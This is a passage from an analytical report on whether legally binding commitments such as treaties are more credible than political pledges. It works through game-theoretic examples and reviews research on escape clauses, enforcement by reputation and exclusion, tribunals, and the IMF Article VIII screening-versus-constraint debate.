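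How people adopt a law may also matter. *Trust and the Law*, a 2022 review of experiments, finds that rules imposed by the experimenter or a single participant tend to replace trust, while rules adopted by referendum tend to increase cooperation. The model of Baker and colleagues cannot represent this difference because behavior in it depends only on payoffs.

Field studies of companies have reached different results on whether contracts and trusting relationships substitute for or complement each other. Rai, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing*, examined 335 outsourcing ventures and found that trust and elements of the contract were substitutes in explaining client satisfaction. *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?* found that the two were complements in exchanges of information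 services, where managers combined more customised contracts with closer relationships. The theory allows for both results. Neither study can easily establish causation, since companies choose their contracts and partners together.

### What happens if the partners forgive a breach

A grim trigger hurts both players, because after a breach each gets 1 a round when they could agree to start again and get 3. If they are sure to do so, the threat does not deter a breach. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists see this as a reason to reject trigger strategies altogether, but leave the question open, partly because real institutions affect whether people renegotiate.

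The problem is smaller if forgiveness takes time. Suppose δ is 0.8, every breach is detected, and the players return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection. The offender loses 2 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 2.88 if there are two such rounds, which is more than the 2 he gained. He loses only 1.6 if there is one, so the promise would need a further breaking cost of at least 0.4. If his partner forgives him immediately, the promise needs the full 2, as in a one-off dealing. A legal penalty is therefore worth most between partners who find it hard to keep punishing each other, such as close allies or a government and its only supplier, provided they don't waive the penalty too.

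The injured player may also have reason to hold out for compensation. Suppose she forgives the offender only after one round in which he cooperates while she defects. She gets 5 in that round, more than the 3 she would get by forgiving him at once. He gets 0 instead of 3, but he accepts because refusing would only delay the return to cooperation. This threat deters a breach if δ is at least two thirds, a stricter requirement than the one half required for a grim trigger, but the injured player wants to carry it out.

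Shorter punishments also have an advantage when players make mistakes, because under a grim trigger one false accusation would end cooperation for good. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, report Downs and Rocke's finding that governments unsure of the domestic pressures they will face also choose agreements with shorter punishments, and therefore get less cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner add that states rarely retaliate against treaty violations. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), for instance, they often settle disputes before any punishment applies. Like a short record of fines, rare retaliation is weak evidence either way.

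### Why the highest penalty is not always the best

So far the gain from a breach has been the same in every round. Rosendorff and Milner study trade agreements in which it varies, because an import surge or an election can suddenly increase the pressure to protect an industry. Their condition for cooperation under a grim trigger has the same form as the one above, but uses the largest possible gain. If the gain from breaking a promise is normally 2 but can reach 6, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation rises from 0.5 to 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75.

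An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations temporarily without breaking the agreement, usually for a fee. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.8 and permanently losing cooperation reduces a player's payoff by 8. The gain from defecting is normally 2 but occasionally rises to 10. Without an escape clause or a penalty, the player breaks his promise when the gain is 10, and cooperation ends permanently. With an escape fee of 3, he cooperates in normal rounds because the fee exceeds the gain of 2. In the exceptional round he defects, pays the fee, and then resumes cooperating.

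The fee has to be between 2 and 8. Below 2 he would use the clause in every round, and above 8 he would rather walk out. Rosendorff and Milner reach the same conclusion in their fuller model, where states negotiate the fee in advance. The institution checks that a state using the clause has paid and tells the others. They also show that an escape clause can keep states in an agreement at any discount factor if the fee is low enough. But they count a round of paid escape as cooperation, and a very low fee would leave little restraint.

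A related legal idea, efficient breach, is that a party should be free to break a contract if it gains more than the other side loses and pays for that loss. In a normal round of the example, a breach reduces the players' combined payoff from 6 to 5. In the exceptional round, it raises the total from 6 to 13, if points are worth the same to both. The partner loses 3, so compensating her with 3 points leaves her no worse off. A fixed penalty of 2 on top of lost cooperation would stop him from defecting even in the exceptional round, and the two would forgo a combined 7 points.

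Heavy penalties can also keep parties from signing. Rosendorff and Milner argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without escape clauses. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who found that states bargain harder over the terms when they expect an agreement to last. Being able to leave temporarily makes the initial terms less important. A promise with a lighter penalty for breaking it may produce more restraint overall, because parties will sign it and it can survive a crisis.

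Using an escape clause must carry some drawback, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the party using it is really under pressure. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) models governments that agree to a low tariff ceiling for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. If governments can use the higher ceiling without consequence, they will always claim that times are exceptional, and the lower ceiling will have no effect. The clause becomes useful if a government using it has to compensate its trading partner, or must set its tariff at exactly the higher level, which is too high to suit a government under little pressure. A waiting period can also discourage misuse. Under WTO rules, a government that has used the safeguard clause to protect an industry cannot use it for that industry again until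 a period as long as the original protection has passed.

Trade practice offers some evidence that governments use an exit more often when they give up less by using it. A government that uses the main escape clause has to compensate its partners or face equivalent retaliation. One that accuses foreign firms of dumping, or selling at less than fair value, can impose duties without compensating anyone. Rosendorff and Milner report 92 American cases under the escape clause law between 1975 and 1990, compared with more than 2,000 uses of antidumping clauses worldwide since 1970. These figures cover different countries and periods, so they are only suggestive.

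A pledge can have an escape clause too, but a party that can reinterpret its own pledge without penalty is like Bagwell and Staiger's governments when they can use the higher tariff ceiling without penalty. Law makes it easier to set a penalty for leaving and to stop the party from changing it later. A pledge can work almost as well if the party names its exceptions in advance and an outsider checks whether they apply.

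Compensation works well for tariffs because money can repair most of the harm. It works less well if the promise protects people outside the agreement, who have no say in the amount, or if one breach can do irreversible damage. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, including the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons, lack the escape clauses common in trade. They attribute such differences mainly to how much domestic pressure varies from one field to another. But the harm from a single breach is also a reason to penalize exit heavily, even at the risk that fewer states will sign.

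## Who imposes the cost when a commitment is broken?

When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages, and the government can seize its assets if it refuses. Nobody has that power over a state that breaks a treaty. Other governments or people inside the state must therefore impose the legal penalty (F) and the loss of standing (L), and they will do so only if they have a reason to.

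### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) gives three reasons why a self-interested state might keep its word: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means that the offender loses its partner's future cooperation, as in the repeated games above. Retaliation means that the partner actively punishes the offender, for example with trade sanctions. Reputation means that other states become less willing to rely on the offender's promises. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) sets out this argument and its limits. Retaliation counts towards F when the law authorises it, and reputation is part of L.

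Reciprocity works badly when a promise protects someone other than the partner. A government cannot credibly threaten to mistreat its own citizens if another government mistreats its citizens. Retaliation burdens the state that carries it out, and when a breach harms many states, each would rather let another respond. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) argues that reciprocity, retaliation and reputation don't really apply to some multilateral treaties, such as the one that set up the court.

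Thompson thinks Guzman dismisses retaliation too quickly. In Thompson's model, a powerful state harmed by a breach can punish it or ignore it, and other governments then support or oppose the punishment. Suppose the state loses 4 units from the breach and would lose 3 by imposing sanctions. It punishes the breach if it expects support, but ignores it if it expects opposition that would raise its loss from sanctions to 5, and a government tempted to break its word can predict this.

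Legal form can affect enforcement even when it adds no fine. Governments that back sanctions risk criticism for supporting a bully, and in Thompson's model that risk is greater when the rule is unclear. A clear legal rule therefore makes punishment less politically risky for those who impose it. A clearly worded pledge might also reduce that risk, but sanctions over a broken pledge are harder to present as law enforcement.

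A different weakness of reputation is that a state loses no standing when it breaks a promise that observers expected it to break. Guzman (2006) shows this with a simple model in *Reputation and International Law*. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to bear a greater burden to keep its promises than a state with a bad reputation. Suppose the limits are 5 and 2. If the burden of keeping a promise is 1, everyone expects both states to keep it, and they earn no credit for doing so. If the burden is 3, the trusted state loses standing by breaking the promise, and the distrusted state gains standing by keeping it. If the burden is 8, everyone expects both states to break the promise, so neither loses standing by doing so. One of Guzman's examples is a state that neglects an environmental treaty because of a civil war.

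The earlier examples held L fixed while the temptation grew. On Guzman's account, L can fall to zero when the temptation is greatest, so a pledge that rests on reputation alone is least reliable in a crisis. A statutory fine doesn't shrink this way, so law has an advantage wherever someone can collect the fine.

### The sceptics' case

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner accept that treaties between two states can support some cooperation, but doubt that treaties can solve problems that require many states to cooperate. In a passage that Guzman quotes, they write that states keep treaties "for the same basic reason they refrain from violating nonlegal agreements", namely fear of retaliation or a loss of reputation. If they are right, making a commitment legal adds little to a state's reasons for keeping it.

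They also give reasons to discount reputation. A state may have a good reputation on trade and a bad one on the environment. It may care more about looking tough than about looking law-abiding. Some treaties are obsolete, and compliance varies widely between treaties.

Guzman replies that these points show only that reputation is one influence among several. Having separate reputations in different areas can even strengthen that influence. If good conduct elsewhere does not improve a state's reputation in trade, each trade promise it keeps or breaks affects that reputation more. Even if reputation matters, one would also expect compliance to vary when the temptation to cheat varies.

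The reply is sound within its limits, but Thompson notes that it leaves Guzman closer to the sceptics than one would expect, since he claims only that reputation makes compliance somewhat more likely. It also does little to show that legal commitments are more credible than political ones, because Guzman himself says that an almost identical argument applies to agreements that aren't treaties. His model explains why states might keep promises in general. Legal promises would be more credible under it only if observers drew stronger conclusions from a breach of law than from a breach of a political commitment.

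### Exclusion from the benefits of membership

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that sceptics look for the wrong kind of enforcement. Law can be enforced by police and prisons, but also by outcasting, which means denying offenders the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland had no king or police, and its courts relied on private people to shun or kill outlaws. The medieval Church could forbid believers to associate with someone it had excommunicated.

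International bodies do similar things today. The World Health Organization can suspend the voting rights of members that don't pay their dues. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel decides whether a state has broken the rules. If that state keeps breaking them, the WTO lets the injured state withdraw trade benefits up to a fixed amount.

Exclusion can also work where reciprocity makes no sense. Nobody would respond to a breach of the Montreal Protocol by destroying more of the ozone layer. Its members trade certain substances only with each other, and they can suspend an offender's trading rights. The treaty restricted this trade to members so that they would have a benefit to withhold from offenders.

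Groups can exclude people without law, as the diamond dealers do. But a legal commitment gives states two powers that a pledge does not. First, a state injured by a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its own treaty obligations. If the other state has only broken a pledge, the injured state can withhold favours but must still honour its treaties. Second, law can oblige other states to join in the punishment. In 1992 the UN Security Council required all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya, and it lifted them in 2003 after Libya had handed over the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Each state would rather leave the punishing to others, and an obligation to punish reduces this problem, though governments may disregard that obligation too.

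Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion fails if nobody detects the breach, or if the offender has little cooperation left to lose, as with Burma under its military government. They also acknowledge that it favours powerful states. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. The United States supplied 58.2 per cent of Antigua's imports in 2007, so a quarrel would have hurt Antigua more than the United States. F was therefore small despite a binding treaty, a tribunal and a favourable ruling.

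### Pressure from inside the state

Voters can punish a leader for breaking a commitment even when foreign governments cannot. The political support that a leader loses at home for breaking a public commitment is called an audience cost, an idea James Fearon developed in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two states in a public crisis can each attack, back down or escalate, and the longer the crisis runs, the more support a leader loses by backing down. The leader who would lose more support is less likely to back down, so the other side has more reason to believe that leader's threat. Fearon suggested that this gives democracies an advantage because their voters can remove a leader more easily.

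Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard disputed Fearon's account in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). They argued that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats to keep their options open, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Their criticism applies fairly strongly to promises of restraint, since a leader who breaks a promise not to build a weapon may lose no support at home if voters want the weapon. Fearon's mechanism requires a promise to be public but not legally binding. Experiments discussed below test whether people punish leaders for breaking promises, and whether they punish them more when the promise was legally binding.

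Organised groups can do more than voters can at an election. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argues that human rights treaties work mainly through domestic politics. Ratifying a treaty can put a reform on the government's agenda, give litigants a rule to rely on in court, and encourage people to organise around a right their government has accepted. She expects the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people there have a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success.

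The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky takes in several of these mechanisms in Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015). He lists five ways in which legal form might promote compliance, most of which need no court:

- Ratification usually requires the legislature's approval, so it signals wider support at home than a pledge by the executive.
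- Officials may feel a duty to obey the law, whatever the penalty.
- States that take legal commitments more seriously will judge a breach by others more harshly.
- Legal commitments influence bureaucratic routines and strengthen domestic advocates.
- Courts can apply a legal commitment, if some court has jurisdiction.

Harsher judgement raises L. Advocates who watch the government raise the detection probability q, and a court can establish who was at fault and add a penalty F. A sense of duty doesn't depend on detection. An official who would feel a breach as a loss of 2 keeps the promise in the earlier one-off game even if nobody could find out. Ratification adds no penalty by itself, but it gives other states some evidence of whether the promise has support.

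Some of the ways to impose costs for breaking legal commitments can also work for political pledges. Bodansky notes that transparency and precise wording make breaches easier to spot whether or not the promise is binding. The regular review conferences of the non-binding Helsinki Final Act gave campaigners in the Soviet bloc something to organise around and drew foreign attention to their governments' conduct. The campaigners needed a published text and an occasion to invoke it, though they would have needed a legal commitment to sue.

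### Why states leave out the tribunal

Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, found that only 20 of 100 treaties in the UN's treaty series had mandatory dispute settlement. If tribunals make promises more credible, states should want them in most treaties. Koremenos's figure of about half is higher than Guzman's 20% because it includes weaker procedures, whereas Guzman counted only advance commitments to accept a neutral third party's decision.

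He finds the usual explanations weak. One is that states want control over their disputes, but a tribunal doesn't stop them negotiating, and 35 to 40 per cent of cases filed at the WTO settle before a panel hears them. Another is that states fear losing, but a state that might lose one case might win another, and the prospect of a ruling makes breaches less likely.

Guzman's own explanation is that when a state loses its reputation, its partner gains little or nothing, whereas the damages a company pays go to the other party. The loss of reputation therefore leaves the two states worse off together, and each knows before signing that it might be the one to break the treaty.

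In this report's example, two states get 3 each if both keep a treaty. One of them has a 20 per cent chance of being able to gain 2 by breaking it, and a further 20 per cent chance of facing an emergency in which a breach would gain it 10. Its partner gets 0 after a breach. A tribunal would name the offender, which would then lose 4 in reputation. Without a tribunal, outsiders can't tell who was at fault, so the offender loses nothing.

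The tribunal deters the breach that gains 2, which raises the combined payoff from 5 to 6, an expected gain of 0.2. In the emergency, the state breaks the treaty anyway and loses 4 that nobody else gains, an expected loss of 0.8. The two states therefore do better without a tribunal. They would want one if the chance of an emergency were only 2 per cent, because the expected loss would then be 0.08. They would also want one if the offender paid the 4 to its partner as compensation, because the payment would not reduce their combined payoff.

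This explains why tribunals are rare in high-stakes agreements, where a loss of reputation seldom changes whether a state complies. It also suggests they should be more common in agreements with many members, who benefit from learning which states they can't trust. Of the 20 treaties in Guzman's sample with mandatory dispute settlement, 12 were bilateral investment treaties, which typically require a state to compensate foreign investors whose property it takes. That fits his account, although the sample is small.

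One objection is that if states could easily settle after a breach, they would avoid the loss and have no reason to leave out the tribunal. Guzman answers that settling is often hard because voters may see a settlement as surrender, whereas a leader who loses a case can blame the tribunal. Some agreements may not need a tribunal because neither side would gain by cheating, as when states choose a common technical standard.

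Guzman's *The Design of International Agreements* applies the same reasoning to monitoring and legal form. States may choose a pledge over a treaty to limit what they would jointly lose in an emergency, so the choice does not prove that they plan to cheat. They still give up some credibility by choosing a pledge. They also weigh only their own losses, and people outside the agreement who depend on the promise might well have preferred a treaty with a tribunal.

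### How a state binds itself

The state can enforce domestic law against private parties, but no higher authority can enforce it against the state, just as none can in international law. Goldsmith, one of the two sceptics, made this point with Daryl Levinson in *Law for States* (2009). A constitution limits the same government that commands the police and the army. If governments often obey constitutional courts anyway, the lack of a superior enforcer cannot by itself show that international law is ineffective.

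Hathaway and Shapiro describe several penalties for breaking American public law. Congress can impeach a president or cut the budget of an agency that ignores its instructions, voters can remove officials, and states that fail to enforce federal law can lose federal money. Most of these penalties require many people to act together, and those people may disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule.

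Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argue in *What Is Law?* (2012) that law can deter broken promises even without an official enforcer. In their model, two buyers can deter a seller from cheating only if both boycott it. Suppose a company would gain 2 by breaking a promise and lose 1.5 for each of its two main customers that left, so that only losing both would deter it. A customer who leaves alone goes to the trouble of switching and achieves nothing, so each leaves only if she expects the other to leave too. If the company promised "adequate" testing, the customers may disagree about whether it broke its word. A public body that rules on the question gives both the same answer, even if it has no power to fine.

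Courts and statutes are well suited to coordinating the people who would punish a breach, because those people already know where to look for a ruling. A clear pledge with a trusted assessor could also do this, and might coordinate customers better than a vague statute that no court has interpreted. Even a government's promise in law may last only as long as enough people would punish its repeal, since a legislature can usually repeal its own statutes.

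The table shows what each channel needs. A third party here means someone with the authority to judge whether a breach occurred.

| Channel | Needs legal form? | Needs publicity? | Needs a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner stops cooperating | No | No, if the partner can detect the breach | No |
| The partner suspends its treaty obligations in response | Yes | No | Sometimes, as at the WTO |
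| Other states or customers trust the offender less | No | Yes | Only if blame is in dispute |
| Members exclude the offender | Only if exclusion would otherwise be illegal | Yes, among members | Often |
| Voters punish the leader | No | Yes | No |
| Advocates campaign | No | Yes | No |
| Advocates sue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Officials feel a legal duty | Yes | No | No |
| Many customers or voters punish together | No | Yes | Yes, unless the breach is obvious to all |

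## Do binding agreements change behaviour, or do willing parties choose them?

Much research has found that states generally comply with the treaties they sign. Fear of the consequences of breaking a treaty may explain this, but states also choose which treaties to join and help to write them, so they may join only those they would have complied with anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug, so that those who take it differ from the rest before the trial begins.

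Screening occurs when the states that sign a treaty are those already willing to comply, and it can make a useless treaty look effective. Suppose 50 states want open markets and keep them open 90 per cent of the time, while another 50 keep theirs open 30 per cent of the time, with or without the treaty. If only the willing states sign, signatories keep their markets open three times as often as the others, even though the treaty hasn't changed any state's behaviour.

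### Easy promises are easy to keep

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States may comply with a shallow agreement because it requires little change. A deeper one gives them more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. Good compliance with shallow agreements therefore doesn't show that states would comply with deep ones without penalties.

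In the promise game used earlier, a penalty of 1 was too small to deter a party that would gain 2 by breaking its promise. If negotiators weaken the terms until the party would gain only 1, it will comply, even though the penalty is no larger.

An agreement with a higher compliance rate can achieve less than one with a lower rate. Suppose 95 per cent of members comply with a treaty that asks for a 2 per cent cut in emissions, and 60 per cent comply with a pledge that asks for a 20 per cent cut. If all members emit the same amount and those that don't comply make no cuts, the treaty reduces emissions by 1.9 per cent and the pledge by 12 per cent. Real treaties may achieve even less than this treaty. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) cites two studies of the Helsinki and Oslo Protocols on sulphur, which found no reduction in emissions beyond what would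 have happened without an agreement.

Making an agreement legally binding may also make it less demanding. Raustiala argues that this trade-off arises because governments that take legal duties seriously may accept them only if negotiators soften the terms or the monitoring. He also notes that states facing especially deep commitments are the least likely to take part. A pledge can sometimes be more demanding. The Basel Accord of 1988 set capital standards for banks, though the committee that wrote it says its conclusions were never meant to have legal force. The trade-off is only a tendency, since the Montreal Protocol was both binding and demanding. But where it holds, treaties will have better compliance records than pledges partly because their terms are less demanding.

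### The dispute over Article VIII

Three papers on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) try to separate the effect of a legal commitment from the tendency of countries already willing to comply to be the ones that make it. A country that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as bills for imports or interest on loans. Members can put off accepting it indefinitely. Once they accept, the obligation is binding and permanent, but the IMF rarely uses its formal remedies against a member that restricts payments again.

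Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, with an average of about 20 yearly observations each. She estimated how likely a country was to restrict payments in a given year, controlling for its growth, trade shocks, balance of payments, reserves, IMF borrowing and time since its last restriction. For otherwise similar countries, the probability was 87 per cent without an Article VIII commitment and 69 per cent with one. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction and was about 2 points after five years, when few countries went back to restrictions anyway.

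Simmons concluded that markets, more than the IMF, enforce the obligation. Article VIII gives investors a clear standard and brings regular consultations with IMF staff, so a government that breaks it risks its reputation with potential trading partners and lenders. In line with this, countries complied more when their neighbours did and when they had a strong rule of law. Democracy made little difference, which fits poorly with the idea that voters punish governments for breaking the obligation.

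In a separate analysis, she found that countries were more likely to accept Article VIII if they traded more or if others in their region had accepted it. But she acknowledged that her estimate of the commitment's effect did not account for how countries came to accept the article. Her main defence was that acceptance is permanent, so over the following decades a country will face crises it did not foresee, when restrictions would be convenient. Many countries still kept their payments open.

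Von Stein reanalysed the same data. In the raw figures, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746) for other countries. But much of the change came before the legal commitment. About four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. After controlling for economic factors, their behaviour in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. The IMF usually urged countries to accept only once they had removed most or all of their restrictions, which helps to explain this pattern.

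Economic control variables cannot account for a government's unmeasured commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three linked equations: one for whether a country accepts Article VIII, one for whether a country that has accepted restricts payments, and one for whether a country that hasn't accepted does so. The method allows the unmeasured influences on acceptance to be correlated with those on restrictions. Among countries that had accepted, the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made them more likely to accept also made them less likely to restrict payments. Among the others, it was −0.34 and not statistically significant.

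She then predicted how the average uncommitted country would have behaved if it had accepted the commitment. In its first year without restrictions, it would have been 13 percentage points less likely to reimpose them. After that the effect almost disappeared, whereas a standard model of the same data gives an effect of 23 points in the second year. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the standard estimate, depending on the year.

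Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not count against constraint. They also objected that von Stein's estimator is statistically inconsistent and relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. They attributed the difference between the two sets of results mainly to the choice of statistical model, and little of it to selection bias. They instead matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar ones that had not, and found effects close in size to those Simmons had first reported.

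They are right that binding agreements can both screen and constrain. Von Stein's own estimate still includes some constraint in the first year, when a relapse is a real danger. But matching compares countries that look alike on measured characteristics, so it cannot rule out von Stein's concern that differences in political will explain the result. Her method tries to account for political will, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to check. The size of the legal effect therefore remains uncertain, though even Simmons's estimate is much smaller than the 50-point gap in the raw figures.

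A treaty can also change behaviour before it binds, if countries lift restrictions to qualify or to build a good reputation. Von Stein thinks this is unlikely to explain the early fall in restrictions. Countries complied most in the year they accepted the treaty's obligations and less afterwards, which would have undone any such reputation. Future signatories had also restricted less than other countries long before they accepted.

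### Paying in advance or paying on breach

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can convince others that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, so that it loses something only if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs, giving up something in advance that it cannot recover whatever it does later. Simmons sees Article VIII as a way of tying hands. Von Stein suggests it works more like a sunk cost, because the political effort needed to qualify deters governments that would later restrict payments.

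The promise game shows what a sunk cost has to do when there is no breaking cost. Player 1 is now one of two kinds of government. If others rely on its promise, a tempted government gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it, while a willing government gets 2 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. Either kind gets 1 if nobody relies on its promise.

A joining fee that is the same for everyone will not separate the willing government from the tempted one. Being trusted raises the willing government's payoff from 1 to 3 and the tempted one's from 1 to 5, so any fee high enough to keep out the tempted government also keeps out the willing one. The requirement has to be harder on the tempted government. Removing currency restrictions for several years works well because it burdens a government that wants restrictions and hardly affects one that doesn't. If joining lowers the willing government's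 payoff by 1 and the tempted one's by 5, only the willing one joins, and others can safely rely on a government that has joined.

With a breaking cost of 2 and no joining cost, both governments would join and both would keep the promise. The difference between the two costs matters most when circumstances change. If a financial crisis tempts a willing government to break its promise, only the breaking cost still affects its decision, because it has already paid the joining cost. Outsiders can therefore learn from screening what kind of government made the promise, but that information becomes less useful as the government or its situation changes.

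Neither method requires a treaty. A company that rebuilds its factory before pledging to cut emissions has sunk a cost without making a legal commitment. But if a treaty needs ratification, a government must also put effort into winning over the legislature before it can join.

### Why governments choose pledges

Willingness to comply is only one influence on whether governments make an agreement binding. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson argued that governments often choose informal agreements because they can conclude them quickly, keep them out of public view, change them easily and avoid ratification. In 1962, for example, the Kennedy administration privately assured the Soviet Union that it would withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have needed the Senate's consent and made the bargain public. Abbott and Snidal add that governments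 may prefer softer agreements when binding terms are hard to negotiate, when they fear losing authority over sensitive matters, or when they don't yet know how an agreement will work out.

Lipson also thought that treaties are more credible than pledges, because by convention a state stakes its reputation on them. The reasons he gave for why states avoid treaties suggest that a simple comparison of compliance rates could favour either form. Governments that are unsure whether they can comply may choose pledges, which would lower the compliance rate for pledges. But governments that trust each other may also choose pledges because they see no need for a treaty, and this would raise the rate.

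A government may sign a binding agreement because others doubt its word. Kiesow Cortez's *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements* argues that governments use international agreements to reassure investors and their own citizens. It cites evidence that policy is more credible where several independent actors must approve changes. Governments that can change policy alone should therefore have more to gain from binding themselves internationally. If the governments most likely to reverse their policies are the ones that sign, comparing signatories with other governments will understate the treaty's effect, just as a drug looks less effective if only the sickest patients take it.

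A government that expects to lose the next election may also sign a treaty to bind its successors to a reform it would keep anyway. Such a treaty affects policy only after the government changes, so a study that ends earlier could wrongly find no effect.

### Why governments sign weak treaties

Elections can also give a government a reason to leave its successor free to break a treaty. Battaglini and Harstad ask why governments negotiate environmental agreements that mostly lack effective monitoring or enforcement. In their model, a government agrees with a foreign country to cut pollution or face a sanction. An election then decides whether a "green" or a "brown" party will be in office when the country has to comply. They call a treaty strong if whichever party wins would comply, and weak if the sanction is too low to guarantee that.

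Suppose the green party would lose 2 by complying, the median voter 3 and the brown party 5. Each would rather comply than suffer a sanction larger than its loss.

| Sanction | Green party | Brown party | What the median voter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Complies | Takes the sanction | Taking the sanction |
| 4 | Complies | Takes the sanction | Complying |
| 6 | Complies | Complies | Complying |

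A sanction of 6 gives the incumbent no electoral advantage, because both parties would keep the treaty. A green incumbent does better with a sanction of 4, because the median voter then wants the treaty kept and only the green party would keep it. A brown incumbent prefers 2.5, because the median voter would then rather break the treaty and accept the sanction, and only the brown party would do so. Either incumbent therefore has reason to sign a treaty under which its opponent would do what most voters oppose.

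If winning the election matters enough, both kinds of incumbent therefore choose a weak treaty, even when a strong one would be better for the two countries, and they may sign a weak treaty even when no treaty would be best. They also tend to promise larger cuts than they would without an election, to make up for the chance that a later government won't comply. In this model weak enforcement helps the incumbent but harms the countries as a whole, whereas Guzman argued that states leave out tribunals to limit their joint losses.

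The model assumes that the foreign country will impose the sanction, but a country that dislikes doing so may not. Battaglini and Harstad describe their evidence, from a large panel of countries and environmental treaties, as preliminary. Still, the model weakens the case for treating a signature as evidence that a government intends to comply, because a government can sign a treaty knowing that its successor may well break it.

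### When only the promiser knows how strong the promise is

A party often knows better than its partners how much a breach would hurt it. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, finds that when only the party itself knows this, a party with a lot to lose gains nothing from being able to keep promises that others couldn't. In the model, one party offers a contract, another acts on it, and the first then honours the contract or defaults. If only the first party knows how tempted it is to default, it gets the same payoff as the most tempted party would get if everyone knew how tempted that party was.

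Li illustrates this with a borrower that offers an interest rate to an investor. If the borrower defaults, a court takes its assets and gives them to the investor. A borrower known to have assets of 1 offers 50 per cent interest, attracts an investment of 0.5 and earns 0.25. A borrower known to have only 0.1 cannot credibly promise more than about 9 per cent, and earns about 0.08. When the investor can't tell them apart, both offer about 9 per cent and earn about 0.08, even if four borrowers in five have assets of 1.

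Suppose a rich and a poor borrower both offer 50 per cent interest. Because one borrower in five would default, the investor puts in only 0.2. The rich borrower repays and earns 0.1, while the poor one defaults and earns 0.3. The rich borrower could instead offer slightly less than 20 per cent. If the investor took this as a sign of wealth, he would still invest almost 0.2, and the rich borrower would earn about 0.16. The poor borrower would not make this offer, because she doesn't pay the interest anyway and the investment would be slightly smaller. The investor can therefore infer that the offer comes from a rich borrower, so the two borrowers would not both keep offering 50 per cent.

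The lower rate can't separate the two borrowers for long either. Once the rich borrower uses it and the investor trusts it, the poor borrower can no longer earn 0.3 at the old rate, so she switches to the lower rate too and defaults. The only terms that last are those a poor borrower would honour. Both borrowers and the investor end up worse off than at 50 per cent.

The result depends on an assumption, called the Intuitive Criterion, that the investor will not attribute an unexpected offer to a borrower who could only lose by making it. Without this assumption, many other outcomes are possible, including the one at 50 per cent. The model also assumes that the parties deal only once, that they differ only in how tempting they find default, and that default cancels the terms of the contract. In earlier models of repeated dealings, private information does affect contracts. Li suggests that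 the difference may come from the repetition or from how those models select among equilibria.

Li extends the result to penalties that compensate nobody, such as a statutory fine on a government agency that fails to pay a supplier. If suppliers can't tell how large a penalty each agency faces, all the agencies contract on the terms available to the one facing the mildest. Raising the maximum fine would then not make agencies more credible if the mildest penalty stayed the same, but raising the minimum would help everyone. Similarly, a company that privately cares a great deal about its reputation gets no credit for it when making a pledge if outsiders think it might care very little. An auditor who could rule out that possibility would improve the terms the company is offered.

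The IMF had such evidence when it urged countries to accept Article VIII, because it could see whether they had already lifted their restrictions, whereas the investor in Li's example sees only the offer.

### What a fair test would hold constant

The Article VIII papers compare a legal commitment with no commitment, whereas the ranking compares it with a pledge. Even if Article VIII had a large effect, a public announcement with the same reviews by IMF staff might have worked as well. A fair test would compare treaties with pledges that make the same demands, account for several other differences between them, and measure how much behaviour changed as well as how often parties complied.

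| Difference between the two groups | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Willingness to comply | The form that willing parties prefer looks stronger than it is |
| Depth | The form with the easier terms has the better compliance record |
| Monitoring | Inspectors deter breaches but also find more of them, so a poorly monitored promise may look well kept |
| Temptation | A promise that has never faced a crisis looks as strong as one that has survived several |
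| Ease of leaving | Parties that can withdraw or rewrite the terms have less need to break them |

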